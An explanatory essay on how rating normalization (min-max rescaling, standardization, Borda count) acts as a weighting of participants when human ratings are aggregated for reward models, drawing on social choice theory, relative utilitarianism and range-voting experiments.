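# Rating normalization and whose judgments count in aggregated AI preferences

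## How ratings from many people become one preference

Rating normalization is the rescaling of each person's ratings before an analyst combines them with other people's. In AI development, participants (called annotators or raters in much of the literature) mostly rate responses, the texts a language model produces in reply to a prompt. Developers use the combined ratings to compare models and to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would score a response. The reward model's scores then guide further training of the language model. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

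Min-max rescaling, a common normalization, stretches a participant's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Standardization subtracts the participant's mean rating and divides by their standard deviation, which gives z-scores. A rank transform keeps only the order of the ratings. The choice among these methods determines how far each participant can move the collective result, though all three look like data cleaning. *ReasonEdit* (2026), for instance, which prepares human scores of written critiques for training a reward model, describes its normalization as score post-processing. It picks the method on fair statistical grounds, since scores on a five-point scale are too lumpy and too far from a bell curve for z-scores to suit them well.

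### From a slider to a trained model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Each participant typed a prompt, saw up to four responses from different language models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. Many datasets only ask which of two responses is better. Kirk and colleagues preferred the slider partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer a response, and partly because analysts can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledged that slider positions are less comparable between people than rankings are.

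In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three participants score each response on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and trained a reward model to predict the scores by minimizing squared error. The single prediction that minimizes squared error against several ratings of one response is their mean, so a developer who trains this kind of model on raw ratings is averaging them, even if no code computes an average. The team also excluded about half of the annotations they collected, some because the participant consistently disagreed with the others. This effectively gave those participants a weight of zero.

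The method of combining ratings can have a large effect on the finished model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and built five training sets from the same toxicity ratings. One kept every rating, and the others used the majority verdict, only the unanimous cases, only the first participant's rating, or the rounded mean. Models trained on the set with every rating cut toxicity by roughly 53% more than models trained on majority verdicts. None of the five methods rescales anyone's ratings, so the study doesn't test normalization, but it concerns the same stage of the pipeline.

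Training can also enlarge small differences in the combined ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats reward modelling as a form of collective choice, gives the formula for an idealized case. After training, the probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(β × reward), where β measures how strongly the training pushes toward reward. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.02. At β = 1 they stay almost equally likely, but at β = 100 the one with the higher reward becomes more than seven times as likely as the other.

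### Why one person's numbers may not match another's

Economists call a number that represents how good someone finds an outcome a utility. A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten, or adding 50 to each, gives new numbers that represent the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can represent the same temperature. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that no unique number represents a person's well-being, any more than one represents their mass, which might be 70 in kilograms or 70,000 in grams. Nebel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's worry that if everybody's utilities double, the numbers don't show whether everyone is twice as well off or someone has halved the unit of measurement.

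A language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, and the policy's value to a person is the average utility of the responses it produces. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which uses the term "reward functions", proves that two utility functions rank all policies the same way only if the policy values under one are a positive multiple of those under the other, plus a constant. Multiplying someone's ratings by ten would not change their preferences between policies, but squaring positive ratings could reverse some of them, even though it would keep the order of single responses.

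The unit doesn't matter, then, when an analyst looks at one person at a time, but it does when the analyst adds people's utilities together. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, states that different people's utilities can be added only if they are in the same units, though their zero points need not match. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, show the same thing in AI training. If a developer adds up several people's reward functions and finds the best policy for the sum, doubling one person's function may change that policy, even though that person's own favourite policy stays the same.

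In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) describe circumstances in which different people's utilities can be measured in a common unit. Luce and Raiffa had remarked in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" against which two people could both measure their utilities. But if everyone values some good, and one more unit of it always adds exactly one to each person's utility, then a utility difference of t means the same for everyone, namely the value of t more units of the good. Several such common units can exist at once, and the sum of utilities will generally rank the options differently under each. Caradonna and Raines leave the choice among them to further economic or moral considerations. Slider ratings are not tied to any such good, and nobody asked the PRISM participants what they would give up to get the better response.

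Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that participants may use a slider differently even when they all see the same line with the same two labels. In their example, one participant's ratings on a 0-to-100 scale stay between 0 and 10, while another's stay between 90 and 100. This is a problem for the usual way of comparing text-generating systems, which is to average each system's ratings over participants and rank the systems by the averages. The average estimates something meaningful only if the participants' utilities share a scale.

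The argument is right, but the example shows a less serious problem than the intended one. If both participants rate every text, the second one's extra 90 points are added to every text and cancel out in every comparison, as Harsanyi's point about zeros would suggest. Their ranges are equally wide, so they have equal influence. The generous participant distorts the result only when the two rate different texts. A better example would be one participant who stays between 0 and 10 and another who uses the full 0 to 100, because a difference in unit still affects the result when everyone rates every text.

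Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do not think standardization is guaranteed to solve the problem. Drawing on work by Craig Boutilier, they say averaging would be legitimate if all participants agreed on the best and worst outcomes and on the utility of each. Translation comes close to meeting this condition because an organizer can show everyone a correct and an incorrect reference translation, but open-ended writing does not, because people disagree about what the best story or answer would be. On a five-point scale, a participant may also regard the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3, and multiplying or shifting the numbers does not correct that unevenness.

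A linear model can describe differences in how people use a rating scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) models a participant's rating of a response as the reward model's score times a slope, plus an offset and noise, where each participant has their own slope and offset. Someone who compresses the scale has a small slope, and someone who is generous throughout has a high offset. Correcting for a positive slope never changes which response that participant likes best, so the correction matters only when their ratings are combined with other people's. Real participants may not follow this linear pattern. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) allows each person to distort the scale in an arbitrary and unknown way.

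### Three participants, four responses, four winners

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen rate responses A, B, C and D on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 86 | 24 | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | 66 | 69 | 70 |
| Chen | 40 | 46 | 49 | 50 |

Each of Chen's ratings is 20 lower than Ben's, so the two hold the same opinion and Ben is just more generous. Both rank D first and A last. Ana ranks the responses in the opposite order. Because her best response is the others' worst, these participants fail Boutilier's condition as badly as possible.

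Adding the raw ratings makes A the winner. Min-max rescaling turns Ana's ratings for A, B, C and D into 1.00, 0.86, 0.24 and 0, and both Ben's and Chen's into 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so B wins. C wins under standardization. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives each response one point for every response a participant ranks below it. Ana therefore gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, Ben and Chen each give 0, 1, 2 and 3, and D wins.

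| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 200 | 198 | 142 | 120 | A |
| Min-max | 1.00 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.00 | B |
| Standardization (z-scores) | −2.07 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 | C |
| Borda count | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | D |

The numbers are invented to make the four rules give different results, and some of the margins are thin. A beats B by two points out of 200. Under min-max, C would have overtaken B if Ana had rated C at 27 instead of 24. The example shows that changing the rule can change the winner even when every opinion stays the same, but not how often that happens with real participants.

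### Normalization as weighting

The first three rules have more in common than the table suggests. Write xᵢⱼ for participant i's rating of response j. Min-max rescaling turns it into

(xᵢⱼ − minᵢ) / rangeᵢ = xᵢⱼ / rangeᵢ − minᵢ / rangeᵢ

where minᵢ is the participant's lowest rating and rangeᵢ the distance from their lowest to their highest. The last term does not depend on j. If everyone rates everything, it adds the same amount to every response's total and cannot affect the order. Standardization has the same form, with the participant's mean in place of the minimum and their standard deviation in place of the range. For both rules, and for the raw sum as well, the difference between the totals of two responses j and k is therefore

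total(j) − total(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢⱼ − xᵢₖ)

with a weight wᵢ of 1 for the raw sum, 1/range for min-max and 1/standard deviation for standardization. Shifts of level have gone. What remains of each normalization is one multiplier per person.

The condition that everyone rates everything matters here. If only Ben had rated A and only Chen had rated D, A would lead D by 60 to 50 on raw averages, although both of them prefer D.

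In the example, min-max gives Ana a weight of 1/100 and gives Ben and Chen 1/10 each, ten times as much. The standard deviations are 41.7 for Ana and 3.9 for each of the others, so standardization gives Ben and Chen about 10.7 times Ana's weight. (Dividing by three instead of four in the standard deviation would shrink everyone's z-scores in the same proportion.) Fix Ana's weight at 1 and let w stand for the weight of each of the other two. The winner then changes at these points:

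| Weight of Ben and of Chen, relative to Ana's | Winner |
|---|---|
| below 1.17 | A |
| 1.17 to 10.33 | B |
| 10.33 to 12 | C |
| above 12 | D |

The value is 1 for the raw sum, 10 for min-max and 10.7 for standardization. Min-max and standardization disagree only because a threshold happens to fall between 10 and 10.7.

The Borda count agrees with the bottom row, but it doesn't belong on this line because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between each person's ratings, not just their overall scale. Ana put 14 points between A and B and 62 between B and C, and the Borda count counts each gap as one step.

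Raw averaging is therefore a weighting rule too, and an analyst has to justify it like any other. It gives everyone a weight of 1, so whoever spreads their ratings most widely has the most influence. Ana rates A 100 points above D, while Ben and Chen each rate D 10 points above A, so her preference outweighs theirs combined. If Ben had expressed the same opinion with ratings of 60, 72, 78 and 80, doubling each gap, the raw totals for A to D would have been 200, 204, 151 and 130, and B would have won.

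If Ana really does care ten times as much as Ben about which response wins, her ratings should count for more in a sum of utilities, and rescaling would erase the information that the PRISM slider was meant to collect. But Ben's narrow range of ratings could reflect either mild opinions or a cautious habit with sliders, and the ratings alone can't settle which. An analyst who averages raw ratings assumes that a point on the slider means the same amount for everyone, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give good grounds for doubting that.

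### Measuring a participant's influence

Weight alone is a poor measure of influence. Ben has ten times Ana's weight under min-max, but only because his ratings span a tenth of the range hers do, so the two differences offset each other. There are several ways to combine weight and ratings, and they can make the same rule look very different.

*Weighted spread* is a participant's weight times the spread of their ratings, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's ratings. If the analyst measures spread by the range, min-max gives everyone a weighted spread of exactly 1, while standardization gives Ana 2.40 and Ben 2.57. If the analyst uses the standard deviation instead, standardization gives everyone the same weighted spread, while min-max gives Ana 0.42 and Ben 0.39. Whether a normalization gives everyone an equal say therefore depends on how the analyst measures spread.

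The *removal effect* is how the result changes when the analyst leaves a participant out. It comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by influence, and it depends heavily on the other participants. The raw sum elects A with or without Ben, even though his ratings narrow A's lead over B from 8 points to 2. Like-minded participants can also hide each other's effect. Under min-max, B wins if the analyst leaves out only Ben or only Chen, so each looks dispensable, but A wins if both are left out.

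A participant's *variance share* is the portion of the variation in the totals that the participant accounts for. It equals the covariance between the participant's weighted ratings and the totals, divided by the variance of the totals. The shares of all participants add up to 100%.

| Rule | Weighted standard deviation (Ana, Ben, Chen) | Winner without Ana | Winner without Ben | Variance share (Ana, Ben, Chen) |
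|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 41.7, 3.9, 3.9 | D | A | 119%, −9%, −9% |
| Min-max | 0.42, 0.39, 0.39 | D | B | −58%, 79%, 79% |
| Standardization | 1, 1, 1 | D | B | −55%, 78%, 78% |
| Borda count | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | D | four-way tie | −100%, 100%, 100% |

(For the Borda count the spread is that of the points each participant hands out.)

The variance share comes from psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement, where test makers have a similar problem. They multiply the score on each section of a test by a nominal weight, then add the results into a composite. A section's effective weight is the proportion of the composite's variance that it accounts for, which can differ a good deal from its nominal weight. Here, the participants correspond to the sections, and the responses they rate correspond to the people taking the test.

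Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, works through a test with 100 multiple-choice questions worth one point each and four written questions worth up to ten each. For multiple choice to supply 60% of the composite's 0-to-150 range, as the test maker wants, the nominal weights must be 0.9 for multiple choice and 1.5 for the written part. Multiple choice then has an effective weight of 58% in the variance of examinees' underlying scores, meaning the scores they would average over many versions of the test. Its effective weight is only 32% in the error variance that comes from the particular questions on one version and affects how examinees compare. A section can therefore account for most of the variance in what the test measures but much less of the noise. Brennan also notes that adding a constant to a section's scores changes none of these results,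 and that multiplying the scores by some factor requires dividing the nominal weight by the same factor to keep the composite unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to normalizing ratings.

In Brennan's test, examinees who do well on one section tend to do well on the other. When participants have opposed opinions, their ratings tend to move in opposite directions, which is how a share can exceed 100% or drop below zero. The formula for effective weight adds the variance of a component's own weighted scores to their covariance with every other component. In the raw sum, Ana's own variance is 143% of the variance of the totals, and her covariance with Ben and Chen subtracts 24 points, leaving 119%. Under min-max, her own variance is 87% and the covariance subtracts 145 points, leaving −58%.

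The covariance part measures agreement. Suppose Ana had shared Ben's opinion and rated the four responses 0, 60, 90 and 100. Her range would still be 100 and her min-max weight still 1/100, but her variance share would be 33%, like everyone else's. A share of −58% therefore cannot mean that Ana has no influence, or negative influence, under min-max. Including her actual ratings changes the winner from D to B, which she rated 86.

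## Min-max rescaling, relative utilitarianism and range voting

Min-max rescaling turns a rating x into (x − min) / (max − min). Ben's ratings span ten points and Ana's span 100, so after rescaling, one raw point from Ben counts as much as ten from Ana.

The method puts everyone's best response 1 above their worst but equalizes nothing else. The ratings in between keep their relative positions, which can decide the result. In the example, B won with 2.06 to C's 2.04. On the rescaled ratings, Ana put B 0.62 above C, while Ben and Chen each put C 0.30 above B. Ana's preference between B and C therefore outweighed the other two combined, even though each of her raw points counted a tenth as much as one of theirs.

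If a participant gives every response the same rating, the range is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper on putting different people's utilities (or different moral theories) on a common scale, leaves such a person's numbers unchanged, since someone who is indifferent between all the options can't affect their order. But a participant with even the slightest preference gets full weight. Suppose Chen rates all four responses at 50. Ana's and Ben's rescaled ratings then add up to 1.00 for A, 1.46 for B, 1.14 for C and 1.00 for D, and B wins. If Chen raises D to 51, Chen's rescaled ratings become 0, 0, 0 and 1, and D wins with 2.00. The PRISM participants never saw the numbers behind their slider, so a one-point gap could easily be accidental.

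### Utilities from gambles

Adding up ratings after min-max rescaling has the same form as relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and chooses the option with the highest sum. Economists who study this rule start from people's preferences between lotteries (gambles that assign probabilities to outcomes), which are richer information than slider positions.

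In this construction, the utility of an outcome between a person's best and worst is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If Ana's rating of 86 for B were a utility of this kind, she would be indifferent between getting B and taking an 86% chance of A with a 14% chance of D. The method works for anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, the consistency conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

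Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all satisfy those axioms, and society prefers whatever everybody prefers (the Pareto condition), then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) points out that they may even depend on what people want. A planner could almost ignore people with "bad taste", or give someone with very unusual preferences extra weight as a form of minority protection, and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Relative utilitarianism removes that freedom by giving everyone the same weight on the 0-to-1 scale, and there are several theorems meant to justify this.

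### How the axioms single out one rule

The best known of these theorems is a response to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet a few modest conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective choice between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) moved the problem to preferences over lotteries and weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting collective preferences respond to the intensity of people's preferences. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

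*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives a two-person example of why Arrow's condition is too strict. The first person's utilities for options f, g and h are 1, 0 and α, and the second person's are 0, 1 and α. If α is 0.01, both find h nearly as bad as their worst option, and if α is 0.99, nearly as good as their best. Each person orders every pair the same way in both cases, so Arrow's condition requires the same collective ranking in both. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so h comes last when α is below one half and first when it is above. A quotation at the head of Dhillon and Mertens's paper makes the general point that one has to look at how two people compare x and y with other things to learn that one of them prefers x to y more strongly than the other prefers y to x.

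Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker form of independence. An alternative is redundant if everyone agrees that it is exactly as good as some particular lottery over the other alternatives. If people change their minds about a redundant alternative, and it stays redundant, the collective ranking of the others must not change. The remaining, milder requirements are that the rule treats people symmetrically, responds in the right direction when someone's preferences change, and does not jump when preferences change slightly. Börgers and Choo note that without the last requirement, a person's weight could depend on how many other people share their preferences.

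Börgers and Choo use a similar set of axioms, and their derivation is easier to follow. They look at the rate at which a planner trades one person's prospects against another's. Suppose the planner shifts one percentage point of probability from Ben's worst outcome to his best. How many points must the planner shift from Ana's best outcome to her worst in order to be indifferent to the whole change, if nobody else cares about either shift? Under relative utilitarianism the answer is always one. Three axioms lead there:

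- *Separability* makes the rate between two people depend only on their own preferences. Each person's weight can then depend on that person's preferences but not on how they compare with others', so minority protection is out.
- *Invariance* is the condition about redundant alternatives. If people's preferences can vary widely enough, it forces each person's weight to be constant, and the planner can no longer mark anyone down for bad taste.
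- *Anonymity* treats everyone symmetrically, which makes the constant weights equal.

The invariance axiom also explains the special role of the range. Everyone regards a redundant alternative as a mixture of the others, so it can't lie above a person's best alternative or below their worst. Adding or removing one therefore leaves every person's range unchanged, but it can change their mean and standard deviation. A rule that weighted people by their standard deviation over a fixed list of alternatives would violate the axiom.

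Börgers and Choo call their result positive, not normative. It describes what a planner's choices would reveal if they satisfied the axioms, and leaves open whether they should. Karni and Weymark (2024) give an ethical argument, which is also much shorter, in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. Their impartiality axiom applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. It requires society to be indifferent as well. They measure strength of preference by the change in the probability of a person's best outcome, so if one lottery is worth a 70% chance of the best outcome to someone and the other is worth 50%, the strength is 0.2.

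The proof is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, society adds up weighted utilities. In the two-person disagreement, one person gains an amount s, the other loses s, and nobody else's utility changes. Society can be indifferent only if the first person's weight times s equals the second person's weight times s, so their weights are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of people. Karni and Weymark need only one set of preferences for this, whereas Dhillon and Mertens, like Börgers and Choo, have to compare society's preferences across many sets.

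The result depends mostly on how strength is defined, though. If strength were measured in standard deviations instead, the same proof would give equal weights to standardized utilities. Karni and Weymark call their measure a normative judgment that treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held in 1938 that any such postulate rests on ethical principle and not on scientific demonstration. They describe their three defences of the measure as contentious, and they don't claim that the theorem is a compelling reason to make collective decisions this way.

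Brandl extends the rule to people who disagree about facts as well as values, by averaging their beliefs and adding up their rescaled utilities. This extension has to deal with spurious agreement, where people agree about a plan for incompatible reasons. Suppose a plan leads to outcome a if an event happens and outcome b if it doesn't. One person thinks the event 90% likely and values a at 1 and b at 0. Another thinks it 10% likely and values a at 0 and b at 1. Both therefore expect a utility of 0.9 from the plan. A safe alternative gives both of them outcome c for certain, which the first values at 0.9 and the second at 0.8, so the first is indifferent and the second prefers the plan. But with averaged beliefs and added utilities, the plan scores 1.0 and the safe alternative 1.7. Brandl therefore applies his version of the Pareto condition only to comparisons that differences in belief don't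 affect.

### Do the axioms suit ratings of AI responses?

The lottery setting fits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses, so a choice between policies is a choice between lotteries. But we lack evidence that ratings measure preferences between those lotteries. Nobody asked the PRISM participants which gambles between responses they would accept, and someone who rates a response 86 may have no view about gambles. Min-max rescaling also doesn't correct for participants who use the scale unevenly, and the theorems don't apply if equal gaps in ratings don't reflect equal differences in preference.

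Karni and Weymark, like Börgers and Choo, also assume that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. No such pair exists for Ben, because Chen has exactly the same preferences. With four responses, the condition can hold for at most three participants, since it fails whenever one person's utilities equal a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Börgers and Choo's proof requires even more alternatives, over six times as many as there are people. They find this reasonable for public policy, where there are probably more possible income tax codes than American citizens. Rating exercises usually have many participants and only a handful of responses, and 1,500 people would require more than 9,000 alternatives. One could count every response a model might give, but then the lowest and highest ratings in the formula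 would have to be taken over all of those responses, and participants have rated only a few of them.

Equal weights may still be right, but a developer can't cite the theorems as proof of that and has to judge the axioms one by one.

Anonymity is a sensible default when developers want to know what the public prefers, but less so for judging the accuracy of medical answers, for example, where many people would want a doctor's rating to count for more. Separability conflicts with ordinary data cleaning. When Wang and colleagues dropped annotations from participants who consistently disagreed with the others, those people's weight depended on how their ratings compared with everyone else's, which separability forbids. Dropping the annotations may be justified if the aim is to remove careless work, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim to have counted everyone's preferences equally. The Pareto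 condition looks the safest, but Brandl's example gives reason for caution even there. Two participants may both give a response top marks, one because they believe its factual claim and like the conclusion, the other because they disbelieve the claim and like the response as satire. Ratings combine what people believe with what they value, and rescaling cannot separate the two.

The invariance condition is harder to judge because participants so rarely agree that one response is exactly as good as a particular mixture of others. The clearest case would be a near-copy of another response, which everyone rates like the original. If everyone then came to see it as a copy of a different response, the condition requires the participants' relative weights to stay the same. That requirement seems reasonable, and min-max rescaling satisfies it.

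### Range voting and the incentive to exaggerate

Summing raw slider ratings is a form of range voting, in which voters score each candidate on the same scale, from 0 to a fixed maximum, and the highest total wins. Voters decide how much of the scale to use. Ben could have rated the four responses 0, 60, 90 and 100, but his ratings spanned only ten points, and range voting adds them up unchanged. Min-max rescaling stretches his ratings to fill the scale. In effect, it is range voting in which every voter must use both ends of the scale.

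Range voters have a reason to exaggerate because they are free to stretch their ratings. Under the raw sum, Ben, who prefers B, could make B win instead of A just by doubling the gaps between his ratings. Under min-max, this would make no difference, because his original and stretched ratings both become 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists as one of the reasons computer scientists normalize that people could otherwise gain influence just by multiplying their numbers.

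Min-max still allows Ben to exaggerate in a second way. Suppose he lowers B from 66 to 60 and C from 69 to 60, a total of 15 points, so that both tie with A, the response he likes least. His rescaled ratings become 0, 0, 0 and 1. The totals are now 1.00 for A, 1.46 for B, 1.14 for C and 2.00 for D, so his favourite, D, wins. The same change wouldn't help him under raw addition, where A would still win with 200 points. It works under min-max because rescaling multiplies the differences between his ratings by ten, including the ones he exaggerated.

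In a large election, a strategic voter should give every candidate either the maximum score or zero. Each point the voter adds raises a candidate's total by the same amount, so if the first point improves the voter's prospects, every further point does too, as long as one ballot barely affects which candidates are in contention. *range voting harmful* (2024) gives a procedure for choosing between the two scores. For each candidate, the voter looks at every pair containing that candidate that might turn out to be the top two. They add up the probabilities of the pairs in which they prefer that candidate, and separately the probabilities of the pairs in which they prefer the other. If the first sum is larger, the candidate gets the maximum, and otherwise zero. A voter who follows this procedure is casting an approval ballot, on which one can only approve or not approve each candidate.

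*Preference Intensity Representation* generalizes the result. A ballot of 0, 0.6 and 1 is a mixture of two others, because casting 0, 1, 1 six times in ten and 0, 0, 1 the other four gives the same average. A ballot is extremal if it is not a mixture of this sort and not equivalent to abstaining. Two additive voting rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections, so adding intermediate scores doesn't help strategic voters. The result doesn't hold for small electorates, such as Ana, Ben and Chen, or the three or so people who rate a typical response in a preference dataset.

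Approval-style ballots needn't be dishonest in the sense of reversing a preference. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, proves that rational voters with statistical information about the candidates' scores vote sincerely and by a simple rule. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* shows that range voters also never have a strategic need to give their true favourite less than the maximum, because raising the favourite's score can change the winner only to the favourite. But exaggeration destroys information about the intensity of preferences. If everyone rated responses using only the top and bottom scores, every participant would already be using both ends of the scale, so min-max rescaling would change nothing and the totals would count approvals.

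Exaggeration works differently when the developer wants the average itself, for example to train a reward model to predict mean scores. A participant who thinks a response deserves 0.6, and expects the average to be 0.4, can pull the average closer to 0.6 by reporting 1. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) derives bounds on how far the average vote can be from the average of people's true opinions. When the average true opinion is near the middle of the scale, the possible outcomes cover a narrower range than under majority voting.

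Switching to another normalization would not remove the problem entirely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalization that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

### How voters use score ballots

Real voters exaggerate much less than the theory predicts. In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) invited voters at four polling stations to fill in experimental ballots right after voting in the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. At Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy, 661 people took part, 56% of those who had voted there. Each completed an approval ballot and a score ballot with a randomly assigned scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5.

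| Hérouville ballots | 0 to 3 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the full extent of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Gave only the lowest and highest scores, all candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Gave only the lowest and highest scores, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |

Very few people voted as the strategic theory prescribes, even when only the candidates with a real chance are counted. Almost everyone gave at least one candidate a zero, so voters who left part of the scale unused nearly always did so at the top. Baujard and colleagues take this to mean that many voters were grading the candidates, and gave no high marks if they thought nobody deserved one, even though this reduced their influence. A voter whose highest score is 3 out of 5 can separate two candidates by at most three points, while a voter who uses the full scale can separate them by five. The paper treats this as a flaw of longer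 scales because it gives unequal weight to votes that should count equally.

Min-max rescaling would repair that inequality by multiplying the first voter's scores by 5/3. Baujard and colleagues describe two ways in which a sincere voter might calibrate a ballot. One is to give the top score to the best candidate standing and the lowest to the worst, which is how relative utilitarianism scales scores. The other is to imagine an absolutely good candidate and an absolutely bad one, and place the real candidates between them. The 35% who left part of the longer scale unused look more like the second kind. Rescaling their ballots as if they were the first kind would record their favourite as perfect. It would also stop voters from choosing to have less influence. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for score voting, defends the narrower ballots as a way of "abstaining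 just a bit" and leaving the decision to others.

The labels on the scale also affected scores. In Strasbourg, some voters scored candidates 0, 1 or 2 and others −1, 0 or 1. Min-max treats these scales identically because they differ only by a shift of one point. But after correcting for that shift, the average score of Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, a minor candidate, was 0.27 on the first scale and 0.52 on the second, while Marine Le Pen's was nearly the same on both, at 0.15 and 0.18. Voters were willing to give a minor candidate a zero on the first scale but reluctant to give the equivalent minus one on the second. No min-max formula could correct this, because the change was in the middle of the scale, which min-max leaves as it is.

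This was an experiment with volunteers at four polling stations, and nothing depended on their scores. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted such a ballot, because parties and the press would explain how to vote most effectively. Paid participants who rate AI responses resemble these volunteers more than they resemble partisans in a real election. That could change if they believed their ratings would determine how a widely used model discusses abortion or immigration.

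### Disputes over the zero-one rule

Under what economists and philosophers call the zero-one rule, each person's best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0. The most obvious objection is that someone who barely cares counts as much as someone with a great deal at stake. For example, two people might rate answers about a drug's side effects, one who takes the drug every day and one who is mildly curious. If they disagree about which answer is best, min-max rescaling gives each of them a full unit of difference between best and worst.

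Defenders have two replies. Karni and Weymark accept the consequence and build it in, on the grounds that differences in people's capacity for well-being should have no ethical significance and a rule should therefore ignore them. The other reply is that a wide range of ratings may reflect only how someone uses the slider, and if a rule rewarded wide ranges, people would soon give more of them. This is a good argument against using raw ratings to measure stakes, but it doesn't rule out finding out about stakes in some other way, for instance by asking participants whether they take the drug, and then giving those who do a larger weight after rescaling.

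Aziz collects seven reasons for working with normalized utilities, but hardly any are reasons for an analyst who normalizes to choose a scale from 0 to 1. Some are ethical. Normalization makes the result independent of each person's unit, shifts attention to the fraction of their possible happiness that each person gets, and gives everyone something like one vote. Another reason is that a utility can be read as a probability, so that 0.86 means being 86% sure of liking the thing. Aziz also includes the strategic reason already described and a technical one he calls somewhat "self-serving", which is that without bounds on utilities, computer scientists can prove very little about how close an algorithm comes to the best possible total.

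The seventh reason is Aziz's own. The closer an option's normalized total is to the highest possible, the less any other option can improve on it for everyone at once, whatever units people's real utilities have. In the running example, C reaches 2.04 out of 2.06, or 99%, so no other response can be more than about 1% better for all three participants at once, measured from each one's worst response. An analyst can accept this guarantee without comparing different people's utilities.

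Much of the literature that Aziz surveys makes each person's utilities add up to 1 instead of setting their range to 1. The economist Amartya Sen raised this possibility in 1970 as an objection to the zero-one rule. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes his doubt that the rule is especially fair, since other systems have "comparable symmetry", such as giving the worst option 0 and making the utilities of all the options sum to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked, similarly, why we should equalize the maximum and minimum and not, say, the mean and the maximum.

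The running example shows that these alternatives are more than a debating point. Each gives Ben and Chen a different weight relative to Ana.

| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Weight of Ben and of Chen, relative to Ana's | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (min-max) | 10 | B |
| Sum of ratings above the worst (Sen) | 8.4 | B |
| Best minus mean (Sepielli) | 12.7 | D |

All three schemes treat the participants symmetrically, so symmetry alone can't decide between them. The invariance condition in the axioms rules out Sen's and Sepielli's schemes, because both depend on a sum or a mean, which, unlike the range, changes when people revise their opinion of a redundant alternative. This is a substantive reply to Sen, though it will persuade only someone who already accepts the condition. List (2002) argues in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that empirical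 evidence can never fix how one person's utility compares with another's, but that one can settle the matter without being arbitrary by giving certain states of affairs normative significance. The zero-one rule gives that significance to each person's best and worst options, which is a moral choice that the ratings can't confirm or refute.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that if well-being is just the satisfaction of preferences, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare people's utilities. This requires that preferences have a top and a bottom, and that the distances in between are meaningful. On this theory, two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied. Saying that one is worse off would bring in some further quantity, such as misery,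 which the theory excludes. The same reasoning applies to two people at the top. Sen objected to the rule as a fairness device, so his objection does not apply to Hausman's argument, which makes no appeal to fairness.

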